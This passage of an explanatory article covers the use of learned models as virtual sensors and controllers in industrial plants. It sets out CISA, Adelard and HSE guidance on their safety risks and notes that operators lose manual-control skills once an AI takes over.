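A learned model can also stand in for a failed sensor. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) found that the longest outage of several sensors increased a model's prediction errors by no more than 9.6%. Some researchers want to run equipment without the physical sensors, as in *RSSM-Based Virtual Sensing and Sensorless Closed-Loop Control for a Multi-Temperature-Zone Continuous Crystallizer*. That may be sensible where a sensor would not survive, but elsewhere it would remove the independent reading that could expose the model's errors.

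### What regulators and guidance ask for

The guidance published so far covers all four problems, in varying detail. Besides the advice from CISA and its partners, the main recent document is *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for Britain's nuclear regulator.

| Problem | Guidance |
|---|---|
| False measurements | CISA: train staff to check AI outputs against other sensors or their own senses |
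| Unfamiliar conditions | CISA: use operators' knowledge to find rare safety-related cases, test away from the live plant first, and set limits at which control returns to a non-AI system |
| Missing hazards | Adelard: AI systems generally lack a specification of expected behaviour, which makes hazards hard to analyse and limits what testing can achieve |
| Later changes | CISA: changes to a process can make a model less accurate, so keep monitoring and validating it. Adelard: proving that a continuously learning system will stay safe is probably infeasible in most cases |

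CISA's voluntary guidance advises companies to compare a system's false positives with how often real problems occur. It says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. The agencies behind the guidance also note that international AI standards mostly address office and business computing, and that AI may not meet the safety standards required in plants.

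British law requires employers to assess the risks of any AI that affects health and safety at work, and to reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE has no separate rules for learned controllers, but it plans to publish new guidance in 2026/27 on how the law applies.

These documents leave most of the engineering to companies. For example, none specifies how many stuck-sensor tests a learned level controller should pass. The fixed limits and separate interlocks at Yokkaichi are a reasonable model, but the interlocks still need their own sensors and regular proof tests.

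Returning control to people also becomes harder over time. Before 2022, the Yokkaichi operators got constant practice at manual control because they adjusted the two valves about every 15 minutes. An operator who joined after the AI took over may have had very little practice, and would probably need to take control when a sensor had failed or the column was behaving strangely. CISA warns about this loss of manual skills. HSE is planning research on how relying on AI affects people's performance in major hazard industries.
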